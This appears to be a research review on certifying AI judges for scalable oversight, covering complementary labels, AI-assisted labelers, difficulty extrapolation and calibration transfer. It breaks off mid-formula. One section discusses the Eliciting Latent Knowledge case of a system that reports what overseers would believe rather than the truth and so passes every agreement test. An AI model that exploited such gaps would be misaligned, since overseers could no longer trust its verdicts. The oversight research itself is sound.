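Some questions span several specialties, so no single expert can answer them. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose using the partial knowledge that specialists have. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the illness isn't heart disease. This judgment is a complementary label, which identifies one wrong option without identifying the right one.

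Suppose that every question has $K$ options, each in a different specialist's field. For each question, the developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in their field. If the specialist says yes, the developer has the true answer, and if not, the developer rules out one option.

Let $A$ be the accuracy of the AI system under test. Let $q$ be the share of questions, among those with a "no", on which the system avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. When the system is right, it always avoids that option. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the $K-1$ wrong options, and the specialist rules out that same option with probability $1/(K-1)$. It therefore avoids the ruled-out option with probability $(K-2)/(K-1)$, and

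$$q = A + (1-A)\,\frac{K-2}{K-1}$$

Solving for $A$ gives the estimator:

$$\hat A = (K-1)\,\hat q - (K-2)$$

Suppose specialists rule out one option on each of 300 four-option questions, and the system chooses the ruled-out option on 20 of them. Then $\hat q$ is 280/300 and $\hat A$ is $3 \times 0.933 - 2$, or 80%. Each mistake the specialists catch stands for three, so 20 caught mistakes imply about 60 in all.

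The estimate is right on average but less precise than one from true answers. Its standard error here is 4.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for 300 true answers. Yin and colleagues show that matching that precision takes $1+(K-2)/A$ complementary labels for each true answer, or 3.5 in this example.

The derivation assumes that each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out. Choosing the specialist at random, before anyone has looked at the question, guarantees this. If specialists could choose which option to reject, they would tend to reject the obviously wrong ones, which a good system rarely picks. If the system's 60 mistakes were all tempting options, and specialists rejected the chosen option in only 6 of those cases, the formula would give an accuracy of 94% instead of 80%.

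The formula also multiplies the effect of the specialists' mistakes. If they wrongly rule out the true answer on 6 of the 300 questions (2%), and the system chose that answer each time, the estimated accuracy drops by six percentage points. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real experts may give biased or uncertain answers and that their fields may overlap, and point to existing variants of the method for such cases.

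In their experiments, Yin and colleagues generated the complementary labels from existing answer keys rather than collecting them from specialists. On MedQA-USMLE, a set of medical licensing questions, 300 such labels gave an estimate of 92.7%, averaged over three runs, the same as the full key gave. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 120 labels gave 59.2% and the full key gave 59.5%, but a single run had a standard deviation of about 9 points. A single run's standard deviation rose to about 16 points on a task with 16 options, based on a small set of Japanese financial reports. These tests confirm the algebra, but they don't measure how reliably real specialists can rule out answers.

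The method is of limited use for agreement certificates. Jung and colleagues' judge chooses between two answers, and ruling out one is the same as choosing the other. With more options, a developer could count how often specialists rule out the judge's accepted verdicts, but the upper bound on judge error would grow with the number of options. With four options, the 8.8% bound from the earlier example of 12 disagreements in 200 would become 26%.

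The method also does not extend beyond what experts know collectively. It assumes that the specialist for the correct option would say yes, so a developer who asked all $K$ specialists would learn the answer. The method requires less expert work because it asks only one of them. Yin and colleagues note that the approach stops working when people can no longer supply even complementary labels.

### Labelers with an AI assistant

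If a developer can't find experts, or the tasks are too hard for them, it can give labelers help from AI. In critique, a model lists possible flaws in an output. In debate, two models argue for opposite verdicts and a person decides between them. In decomposition, a model splits the task into smaller claims a person can check one by one. The certificate then guarantees agreement with the verdict people reach with this help.

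The argument for calibrating on people helped by AI is that confirming a flaw is often much easier than finding it. A mathematician who has overlooked a gap in a proof may recognize it at once when a model points to the line. The FrontierMath review is encouraging here, since people accepted many corrections after an AI-assisted search. But when the assistant flags nothing, the person learns only that it didn't find a flaw.

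If the assistant misses a flaw, a judge built from the same or a similar model is likely to miss it too. Suppose a judge is wrong on 13% of items and unassisted labelers are wrong on 15%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 76% of items. Assistance reduces the labelers' error rate to 8%, but the assistant causes all the remaining mistakes, and the judge makes them too. The judge now disagrees with the labels only on the 5% of items where it alone is wrong, so agreement rises to 95%. The judge now qualifies for a certificate, although it is still wrong on 13% of items.

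*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how people judge with help from AI. In one, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, talked with GPT-3.5, and answered again. The model's direct answers were right on exactly three of each person's four questions, and participants knew it was right most of the time but not always.

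Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, below the model's own 75%. Each person answered one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and only 72 of the 192 people ended up with the right answer. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed contradictions in the model's replies, pieced together the answer from those replies, or both.

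These results roughly show what a certificate would have measured. A judge that always gave GPT-3.5's direct answer would agree with the assisted verdicts on about 77% of questions and be correct on 75%. Before the conversation, participants had given that answer a probability of only about 53%, so most of the agreement came from the assistance.

Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation, much like a one-round debate. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and the planned test found no reliable benefit. An exploratory analysis found that they were more accurate than the others on items where the model was wrong. A certificate most needs independent labels on those items, so the finding is worth pursuing, but the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

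The other experiment gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions from similar fields. For each question, they read an answer and argument from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. The freelancers were right on 73% of questions with the list and 74% without it.

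The research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias. People may have counted support for any part of the AI's argument as support for its conclusion. A second wave of participants earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer, and their confidence in wrong answers still rose.

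Ten more people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, and their average accuracy was also 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 assisted participants. The standard deviation of individual scores was 12 points in this group, but only 4 among people who had seen GPT-4's answer and had no list. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the pattern suggests that the AI's answer drew people toward the same verdicts. A majority vote wouldn't remove mistakes that people took from the same assistant.

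Both models date from 2023, and experts judged only about 40% of GPT-4's research suggestions likely to be useful, so a better assistant might well have raised accuracy. But if people mostly defer to the assistant, the improved labels are largely its own answers, and the certificate measures how well two AI systems agree.

Experts may defer too. In the business study, graders who worked independently came within ten points of the AI judge's score only 40% of the time, but experts who reviewed its gradings found 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable. This doesn't prove deference, since a score that is 15 points off may still be acceptable. But a developer who records "acceptable" as the human label will measure much higher agreement than one who asks experts for a score before showing them the AI's.

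Earlier experiments were more favorable to AI assistance. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who talked with a model did better than people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the model. This strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, which becomes less common as models improve.

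Several experiments found that debate helps human judges more than a single AI adviser does. But the researchers made the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, so anyone who trusted it would have been right only half the time. A real assistant would normally give its own best answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges more than a modern frontier model that simply gave its best answer.

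There is less evidence on decomposition. Recchia and colleagues had a model split AI answers into single facts, checked each fact by web search, and asked a model for an overall verdict. These verdicts were no more accurate than those from asking a model directly. No people judged the pieces, so we can learn little from this result about human labelers. Decomposition also can't reveal an error in how the pieces fit together, as when ten sound papers rest on one mistaken theory.

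### Scoring assisted non-experts against experts

Researchers usually test AI assistance with a method called sandwiching, so named because the model's ability lies between that of the participants and that of experts. They give non-experts some form of help with questions whose answers experts have verified, then score the non-experts' verdicts against those answers. In Recchia and colleagues' experiments, which follow this design, unassisted participants scored 55%, the model scored 75%, and specialists had checked the answers.

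Sandwiching has an advantage for certificates because it measures the label error of assisted people on a stated set of questions, and the bounds on judge error require that number. If a method brought non-experts to 97% accuracy on such questions, a developer could calibrate on their labels for questions of the same kind and save the experts' time.

The measurement scores non-experts against experts' answers, so it can't be used on questions that no expert can answer. Even on questions that experts do answer, the score can't show that anyone has surpassed them, just as agreement can't show that a judge is better than its labelers. If 10% of the experts' answers are false, non-experts who always find the truth score 90%, while those who repeat every expert error score 100%.

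A developer who uses assisted labels on harder questions has to assume that the help works as well there as it did in the test. But the freelancers in the test could check GPT-4's claims against web pages about surgery and contract law, which exist because experts already understand those subjects. A question that no expert can answer may have no such pages, and the labeler may have to rely on the assistant alone.

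## Extrapolating from easy tasks to hard ones

If nobody can label the hard items, a developer can certify a judge on items that people can label and then rely on it for the rest. The certificate doesn't cover the hard items, because they aren't exchangeable with the calibration items. People who defend this approach usually accept that, but argue that a judge that has graded a thousand ordinary proofs correctly has probably learned something about proofs in general that should still apply to proofs too long for anyone to follow. The strength of this argument depends on what exactly should carry over.

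### Accuracy, ranking and the certified error rate

Three properties of the judge might carry over from easy items to hard ones: its accuracy, the ranking of its confidence scores (verdicts with higher confidence are still right more often), and its error rate on verdicts above the confidence threshold that the developer fixed on easy items. Only the third would extend the certificate to hard items, and it can fail to carry over even when the other two carry over perfectly.

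Suppose that all labels are true, so that disagreement and error are the same thing, and that the developer wants 95% agreement. The judge grades 1,000 easy items and 1,000 hard ones. Both sets break down in the same way, but the judge is more confident on the hard items:

| Items in each set | Judge right | Confidence on easy items | Confidence on hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 490 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
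| 300 | 240 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 200 | 70 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The judge is right on 80% of each set and ranks its verdicts identically on both. On the easy set, a threshold of 0.90 accepts the first 500 items, with 10 errors. The error rate is 2%, with an upper bound of about 3%, so the threshold passes. A threshold of 0.80 would accept 800 items, with 70 errors, and fail. On the hard set, the threshold of 0.90 accepts the first 800 items, and 8.75% of those verdicts are wrong.

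A developer who knew about the shift would raise the threshold to 0.95 to restore the 2%, but detecting the shift requires labels on hard items.

Accuracy and ranking are still useful without the third property. A judge that ranks well can pick the best of several answers or identify which verdicts most need review. But the developer can't use it to determine how many of the accepted verdicts are wrong.

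### Evidence that skill carries over

The modern discussion began with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 paper by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI. They wanted an analogy for people supervising a superhuman model, so they had a small model supervise a large one. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, errors included, and asked whether it would copy those errors or do better than its supervisor. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

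$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on true labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

The student, GPT-4, beat its supervisor. On standard language tasks, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 when trained with an extra term that reinforced its own confident answers. It did much worse as a reward model, usually recovering only about a tenth of the gap. Reward models score chatbot answers, so they are the closest thing in the study to an AI judge.

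In 2024, two groups varied the difficulty of the training items instead of the quality of the labels. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) summarizes both studies. Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions in the same field as models trained on hard ones. Sun and colleagues found that a model trained to solve easy problems doesn't necessarily solve harder ones, but a reward model trained on easy problems can still score solutions to harder ones usefully. This second result is the best early evidence for the extrapolation reply, because it concerns judging. However, Sun and colleagues used the reward model to choose among candidate solutions and to train solvers. Choosing among candidates depends only on how the scores rank them, so a reward model can do it well even when its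 scores are far too high.

Kordi and colleagues then challenged the 2024 results. Earlier studies had mostly measured difficulty by human standards, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. Kordi and colleagues measured it by how models actually perform. They collected the published results of thousands of language models on six datasets and fitted a model from educational testing, in which the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

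$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. They sorted each dataset into ten bins by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one bin, and tested it on the other nine. They did this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

The gains were largest on neighboring bins and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, training on the easiest bin helped on nearby bins but not on the harder half. At large gaps, training sometimes made a model worse. Training on hard questions also often did nothing for easy ones.

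This is a real problem for the claim that easy data is enough to teach a skill, but it is weaker evidence about judges, because Kordi and colleagues trained models to answer questions, not to grade answers. They also started from models already tuned to follow instructions, and each bin held between about 75 and 1,200 questions, so there may have been little left to gain at any difficulty. On one dataset, ARC, the gains were close to zero at every difficulty.

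They also found, more importantly here, that difficulty for models had little to do with difficulty for people. School grade and similar measures of human difficulty correlated weakly with model difficulty on ARC, and not at all or negatively on MMLU-Pro. This gives the extrapolation reply some support, because an item too hard for people may be ordinary for the judge. But it also means that a developer can't use human difficulty to predict where the judge will start to fail, which could be on items that look easy to people.

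### What happens to thresholds and probabilities

Badshah and colleagues ran the most direct test of the certified error rate. They set a threshold for at most 10% disagreement on one benchmark, applied it to another, and averaged over 500 random splits. Disagreement stayed within the limit between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two sets of chatbot comparisons of similar difficulty. When they set the threshold on the easier RewardBench, disagreement on the harder benchmarks rose to as much as 20%. Thresholds set on the harder benchmarks were too strict for RewardBench, where disagreement was only 3.5% to 6.7%.

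So a developer who certified 90% agreement on easy comparisons could get 80% on hard ones. People had labeled all of these comparisons, so even the hard benchmarks were well within what humans can judge. The failure also doesn't require anyone to try to fool the judge. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) studies how a judge's calibration changes between domains and treats this as a separate problem from the gaming of judges.

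*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) reports more favorable results for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps. Its calibrator estimates the chance that an agent's attempt succeeded, using logistic regression on 48 features of the attempt. These include the model's confidence in its words at the first and last steps and how much that confidence varied along the way. An AI judge decided which attempts had succeeded, and it agreed with experts on 90% to 95% of a checked sample.

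They trained the calibrator on one benchmark, applied it to others, and measured how well it transferred in two ways. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate. Each pair of figures lists the transferred calibrator first, then one trained on the target benchmark.

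| Trained on, applied to | Ranking score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, HotpotQA | 0.732, 0.729 | 0.070, 0.082 |
| SimpleQA, GPQA | 0.629, 0.706 | 0.304, 0.102 |
| MMLU-Pro, StrategyQA | 0.689, 0.665 | 0.028, 0.055 |
| MMLU-Pro, MATH500 | 0.792, 0.816 | 0.081, 0.048 |
| MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.645, 0.644 | 0.504, 0.031 |
| Seven benchmarks together, GAIA | 0.647, 0.686 | 0.118, 0.142 |

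The main result, in the last row, is that the pooled calibrator had a lower calibration error on GAIA, a set of open-ended assistant tasks absent from its training data, than a calibrator trained on GAIA itself. Training on varied tasks seems to have been important, because calibrators trained on a narrower range had errors of about 0.26. But the pool included GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two of the hardest question sets available, with known answers, so the result shows transfer to a new kind of task, not from easy tasks to hard ones. An average calibration gap of 12 percentage points is also large when the goal is to certify an error rate of 5%, and the pooled calibrator was slightly worse at ranking attempts than the one trained directly on GAIA.

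The row for Humanity's Last Exam closely resembles the invented example above. The calibrator from MMLU-Pro had the same ranking score as the one from the exam itself, but its calibration error was 0.504 instead of 0.031. This was almost certainly overconfidence, since the agents failed most of the exam's questions. Difficulty may not be the only cause, because MMLU-Pro is multiple choice and much of the exam isn't. Zhang and colleagues blame the change in answer format and reasoning style. They found that the calibrator transferred well to StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions have short answers like MMLU-Pro's.

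*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it varies the difficulty while keeping the subject the same. It uses a judge built by FuturixAI, where Agnihotri and Kapoor work. The judge reads a solution to a math problem, without seeing the reference answer, and gives a probability that the final answer is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 labeled answers of mixed difficulty from other models, then used it as the reward for training a small model of 1.7 billion parameters.

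The judge was slightly too cautious on the full set of training problems but overconfident on the 1,758 that the small model mostly failed. On those problems, it gave the small model's answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were correct. It still ranked the answers well, with a score of 0.89.

At a cutoff of 0.5, the judge passed 65% of the correct answers and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers with 170 correct, it would pass about 110 correct answers and 80 wrong ones. Roughly two in five of the answers it passed were wrong, even though it ranked answers well.

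A change in how often answers are right is enough to produce this pattern. In the calibration set, 36% of answers were correct. Suppose a certain score is four times as common among correct answers as among wrong ones. Answers with that score are then right 69% of the time. If only 17% of all answers are correct, those with the same score are right 45% of the time. The judge distinguishes right from wrong as well as before, so its ranking score doesn't change, but its probabilities are now too high. If more answers are right than in the calibration set, the probabilities are too low, which fits the slight underconfidence on the full set. According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), people are similarly overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

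The finding of overconfidence counts against the company's product, so the company's interest makes it more credible, if anything. The favorable findings deserve more caution. Training on the judge's scores over the full set raised the small model's accuracy on MATH500 from 72.2% to 76.8%, about as much as training on the answer key did. This suggests that a judge can be useful without reference answers, but the result comes from a single run, in mathematics only. Also, "hard" here means hard for a small model. The judge was fifteen times larger, and every problem had a known answer.

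Agnihotri and Kapoor also transferred the calibration from mathematics to four other domains. In all four, it reduced their own judge's calibration error, but the same procedure increased the error of an ordinary judge on the same underlying model. Whether a calibration transfers therefore depends on the judge as well as the tasks.

*Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) tested several ways of correcting a judge so that its ratings match the spread of ratings people give. It transferred each correction between seven benchmarks with five-point scales. Its error score compares the judge's predicted ratings with individual people's ratings, and lower is better.

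| Method | Correction from another benchmark | Correction from the same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.096 | 1.096 |
| Formula that remaps the judge's probabilities | 0.732 | 0.489 |
| Fine-tuning the judge | 0.786 | 0.450 |
| Adjusting the judge's internal activations | 0.850 | 0.473 |

The simplest correction transferred best, keeping about 60% of its benefit. The two more flexible ones did better on the benchmark they were fitted to and worse on others, presumably because they captured more that was specific to that benchmark. Some transfers were nearly perfect, such as from the fluency of summaries to their consistency, while others made the judge worse than it was without correction. Lyu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. The results show that a judge's calibration often doesn't carry over to other benchmarks, but they concern subjective ratings and don't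 separate easy benchmarks from hard ones, so they can't show how calibration changes with difficulty.

Both studies suggest recalibrating with a small set of labels from the target task. Lyu and colleagues found that 100 labeled items from the target benchmark brought the simple correction close to its best performance. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that 100 labeled answers reduced their judge's calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090, and they propose the same fix for hard mathematics. Recalibration therefore needs few labels, and it makes extrapolation unnecessary wherever people can supply them. Extrapolation is still the only option for tasks too hard for people to label, and its accuracy is hardest to check on those tasks.

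### Reweighting and the need for overlap

The usual adjustment for a change in the mix of items gives each calibration item a weight, which is how common that kind of item is in the new stream divided by how common it is in the calibration set:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{cal}}(x)}$$

The developer then computes the disagreement rate with these weights. Suppose a calibration set has 900 short proofs and 100 long ones, and the judge disagrees with people on 2% of the short proofs and 10% of the long ones. The observed disagreement rate is 2.8%. If half the proofs in the new stream are long, each short proof gets a weight of about 0.56 and each long one a weight of 5. The weighted rate is then 6%.

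The correction makes the estimate less precise because a few items now heavily influence it. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, which is about 360 for the 1,000 labels here. With 995 short proofs and 5 long ones, it would be about 20, too small to certify a 90% agreement rate even if the judge never disagreed with the human labels. With no long proofs, the formula for the weights divides by zero, and no choice of weights can make up for the missing data.

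Statisticians call the missing condition overlap. It requires every kind of item in the new stream to have some chance of appearing in the calibration set. Superhuman outputs fail this condition by definition, because the calibration set includes only outputs that people can label.

A developer can easily miss this failure, because the weights depend on measured features. If people can judge some 300-line programs but not others, the labeled and unlabeled programs will overlap heavily in length, and weighting by length will produce a plausible estimate. But the labeled programs are the ones that people could understand, and the judge may find them easier too. The method assumes that labeled items are typical of items with the same measured features, but whatever prevents people from labeling an item may also make the judge fail on it.

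A more promising correction needs no labels from the hard stream. It reuses the formula by which Feng and colleagues infer a failure rate from a judge's verdicts, and assumes that the judge's two rates are the same on hard items as on easy ones. If the judge passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and passes 25% of the hard answers overall, the share $R$ of right answers satisfies

$$0.10 + 0.80\,R = 0.25$$

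so about 19% of the hard answers are right, and about 68% of those the judge passes are right. The developer has learned from unlabeled outputs that a pass now means much less than it did.

But wrong answers to hard questions may well be more convincing than wrong answers to easy ones. If the judge passes 20% of the wrong answers instead of 10%, the same overall pass rate of 25% implies that only 7% of all answers are right, and only about 26% of the answers that pass. The two cases can't be told apart from the unlabeled outputs.

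*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines a similar shortcut, in which developers measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for other models. Reusing them is sound if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right. Even moderate departures from that condition distorted estimates of a model's accuracy, and distorted comparisons between models more.

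### Predicting the truth or predicting what people believe

A judge's errors may grow on harder items, but a deeper objection is that the judge may never have been predicting the truth. Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, described this problem in a 2021 report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch through a camera and train a second system to answer questions about what happened, such as whether the diamond is still there. For training, they use cases in which the camera shows the truth. In those cases, a system that has learned to report what happened gives the same answers as one that has learned to predict what a person would conclude from the video. But if a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the first system would answer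 that the diamond is gone, and the second would answer that it is still there.

Let $T(x)$ be the true verdict on an item and $H(x)$ the verdict a person would reach. If the calibration set contains only items that people judge correctly, then $T(x) = H(x)$ on every item in it. A judge that computes $T$ and a judge that computes $H$ both match every label, so they meet any agreement target and get the same certificate. If people are wrong about a superhuman output, only the judge that computes $T$ is right about it.

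False labels make the problem slightly worse, because only the judge that computes $T$ disagrees with them. A developer who picks the judge with the highest agreement with the labels will therefore pick the one that predicts human belief.

A developer could respond by adding items on which most people are fooled but a careful investigation later found the truth. This rules out a judge that predicts quick human impressions, but not one that predicts what careful investigators would conclude. That judge is wrong only where the investigators are fooled too. Like expert labels, the added items raise the ceiling but don't remove it.

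The case for optimism is that, although both judges fit the data, the accurate one may be easier to learn. A model that writes secure code presumably has some internal representation of whether code is secure. Reporting this may be simpler than simulating a reviewer who reads the code, misses things and reaches a conclusion. The weak-to-strong experiments give this some support. GPT-4 could have learned to reproduce the small model's labels, including the mistakes, but to a considerable extent it gave the right answers instead.

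Burns and colleagues pointed out why this may not extend to human supervisors. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so human errors may be much easier for them to imitate than a small model's errors. For a judge trained on human text and human ratings, predicting what people would say may be easier than working out the right answer. Which is easier probably varies by subject, and a judge may do some of each. Agreement data from items people can judge can't show which a judge is doing, but tests on items where people are known to be wrong can.

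### Tests with withheld answers

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute raise a more general objection while discussing how to train AI agents for safety research. Some research tasks are hard to supervise, so a developer might train agents on a related task with better feedback. For example, agents might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests so that they become good at designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The two tasks look similar, and an agent good at the first may well understand what drives models' behavior. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, the agent has learned to predict flawed tests. To find out whether the skill carried over, the developer would have to evaluate the agent's experiments, and nobody can do that reliably.

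Bowkis and colleagues also question the most common evidence for optimism. Models trained heavily on tasks with checkable answers also turn out to be good at tasks without them, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues think human feedback on writing, which people can judge well, explains this better than skills carrying over from the checkable tasks.

The argument applies to judges. A developer can measure how a judge's error rate changes between any two groups of items that people can label, but can't measure how it changes from the hardest of those items to the ones that people can't label.

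One reply is that developers can test the step from easy tasks to hard ones on the stand-ins that Bowkis and colleagues recommend, which are tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't. Developers calibrate the judge on items that non-experts can label, apply it to items that only experts can judge, and then count its errors against the experts' withheld answers. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using completed research projects whose results appeared after a model's training data ends, so that the model can't have read about the outcome of the work it judges.

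Such a rehearsal can show that an extrapolation fails. Badshah and colleagues' experiment is a rough example, and the disagreement rate in it doubled. A developer could respond by building in a margin. If the error rate at most doubles in many rehearsals, a developer who needs 90% agreement on hard items could certify 95% on easy ones. This is a reasonable policy, but it can greatly reduce coverage. Going from 90% to 95% roughly halved the coverage of Jung and colleagues' judges on summaries.

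Passing the rehearsals is weaker evidence than failing them, because a language model judge may have seen the answers in training. In a test that hides medical answers from non-experts, for example, the judge was probably trained on textbooks that contain them. No textbooks cover superhuman questions, so the judge loses this source of accuracy on the questions the developer needs it to judge.

Completed research avoids this problem if the results are recent enough. But it has its own bias, because it includes only questions that people eventually answered and whose answers they could confirm. Suitable projects are also scarce, and each new model trained on more recent data makes some of them unusable.

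A series of tests on progressively harder questions can still justify a good deal of trust. Suppose a judge calibrated on students' labels holds up on graduate-level questions, and one calibrated on graduates' labels holds up on professors' questions. If the judge finds different things hard than humans do, there is little reason to expect it to fail exactly at the limit of human ability. But a judge that predicts human belief could pass every test, since the professors' answers are still human beliefs, and then fail beyond that limit.

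Bowkis and colleagues allow that researchers could predict the judge's behavior on hard items without measuring it if they understood well enough how training on one task affects performance on another. Rehearsals would provide some of the evidence for such a theory, but the resulting confidence would rest on the theory rather than on the certificate.

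## Calibrating on tasks with a mechanical check

The certification procedure can use labels from any source, because the binomial bound needs only a reference verdict for each calibration item and a count of how often the judge differs from it. A developer can therefore replace the human labels with verdicts from a mechanical checker, such as a proof verifier or a test suite, which needs no human judgment of the item. The same steps then certify that the judge's accepted verdicts match the checker's at the chosen rate.

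Calibrating against a mechanical check answers the ceiling argument, because a checker can be right where people can't judge. A computer can verify every inference in a formal proof far too long for anyone to read. In the bounds on judge error, $e$ becomes the checker's error rate. If $e$ is zero, a judge with 95% certified agreement is right on at least 95% of accepted items, however hard they are for people.

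A developer who could run the checker on every output wouldn't need a judge. The judge is useful when checking is expensive or the verdict comes too late:

| Checker | What it decides | Why a judge may still be needed |
|---|---|---|
| Proof verifier | Whether a formal proof establishes a formal statement | Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language, and translating them takes work |
| Test suite | Whether a program behaves as expected on chosen inputs | Much new code has no independent tests |
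| Experiment | Whether a predicted effect appears | The experiment may take months |
| Resolved forecast | Whether the predicted event happened | The event may be years away |
| Completed research | Whether later results confirmed a claim | New research has no later results yet |

The developer calibrates the judge on items that already have a verdict and uses it on the rest, so the two groups must be exchangeable. Delayed verdicts can easily break this assumption. For example, forecasts that resolve within six months concern near events, so a judge certified on them is not certified for forecasts about the next decade.

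Outcomes also depend partly on chance. Suppose a forecaster knows that each of 200 events has a 70% probability and predicts that all of them will happen. About 60 won't, so the forecaster misses a 90% accuracy target, although nobody could have done better with the same information. Researchers therefore usually score the probabilities themselves. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

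As in tests on completed research, the model must not have seen the outcomes in training. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) used only questions released after the training cutoff of their forecaster, GPT-5.1. They also limited its web search to sources published before each question's release.

### Certifying verdicts on factual answers

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* applies the certification procedure to questions of fact. One language model answers a question, and a judge that can't see the answer key decides whether the answer is true. If the judge is confident enough, its verdict stands. Otherwise the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. If the judge is still too uncertain, it abstains.

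This procedure needs two thresholds, one for verdicts from memory and one for verdicts after the search. For any pair of thresholds fixed in advance, the binomial bound from Jung and colleagues' method limits the error rate among accepted verdicts, with $\delta$ set to 0.05. The researchers sampled 2,000 questions from each of four benchmarks and calibrated on a random half, repeating the split 100 times.

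The search step raised coverage on Natural Questions, a set of search-engine queries, from 7% to 82% when Qwen3-8B both answered and judged and the tolerated error rate was 20%. At a tolerated rate of 5%, coverage in the same setup was zero, and it was at most 21% for any combination of models and benchmark. A confidence score that required fine-tuning the judge did better in some cases, raising coverage at the 5% rate from 0% to 71% on one benchmark.

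The researchers' control experiment only partly supports their claim that the gain from searching comes from the evidence it finds. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, coverage at the 20% level was 5% without the second step and 74% with it. Coverage was already 57% when they ran the second prompt without search results, so most of the gain on this benchmark seems to come from the changed prompt.

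The main experiments also choose thresholds in a way the guarantee doesn't cover. With 1,000 calibration items there can be up to a million pairs of thresholds, and the experiments use the pair with the highest coverage among those that pass, but the bound holds only for each pair separately. The researchers acknowledge this and also report a version with a Bonferroni correction, which restores the guarantee but lowers coverage from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA.

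The average error rate stayed within the target in every configuration, even without the correction. But the guarantee is that at least 95% of individual calibration sets meet the target, which an average doesn't show. A developer could probably recover some of the lost coverage by ordering the threshold pairs in advance and testing them in sequence, as Jung and colleagues do with single thresholds.

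The reference verdicts relied on each benchmark's answer key, which people supplied. Another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether an answer meant the same as the key. This matching step has a large effect on the certificate. With a 14-billion-parameter judge on Natural Questions and a tolerated error rate of 15%, coverage was 56%. When the researchers required the answer to match the key word for word, or to share enough words with it, coverage fell to zero. The judge and its verdicts were the same in each case, but the stricter rules rejected correct answers with different wording, so the judge appeared to make more mistakes.

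The answer keys can also be wrong. One question asks which North African country's flag is just the color green, and the key lists Libya. The top search result describes that flag in the past tense, and Libya replaced it in 2011. If a model answered that no country has such a flag today, a judge that accepted the answer would be right but would be marked wrong.

### Certifying the start of a chain of reasoning

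A model's worked solution often starts well and then goes wrong. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, certify the part before the mistake. A scoring model gives each step a risk score, and the method keeps the longest initial run of steps whose scores don't exceed a threshold $\lambda$. The kept part counts as a failure if it contains a step that the reference labels mark as an error.

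In one of their examples, James has 30 fire cards, 20 grass cards and 40 water cards. He loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards, and the question is what percentage of his cards are now water cards. The model correctly finds the initial total of 90 and the 32 remaining water cards, but then gives the new total as 104, without subtracting the lost cards. That step has a risk score of 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so the method keeps only the two steps before it. Another model continues from there, finds the correct total of 96 and answers 33%.

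To set the threshold, the developer counts the failures among $n$ calibration solutions and picks the largest $\lambda$ that satisfies

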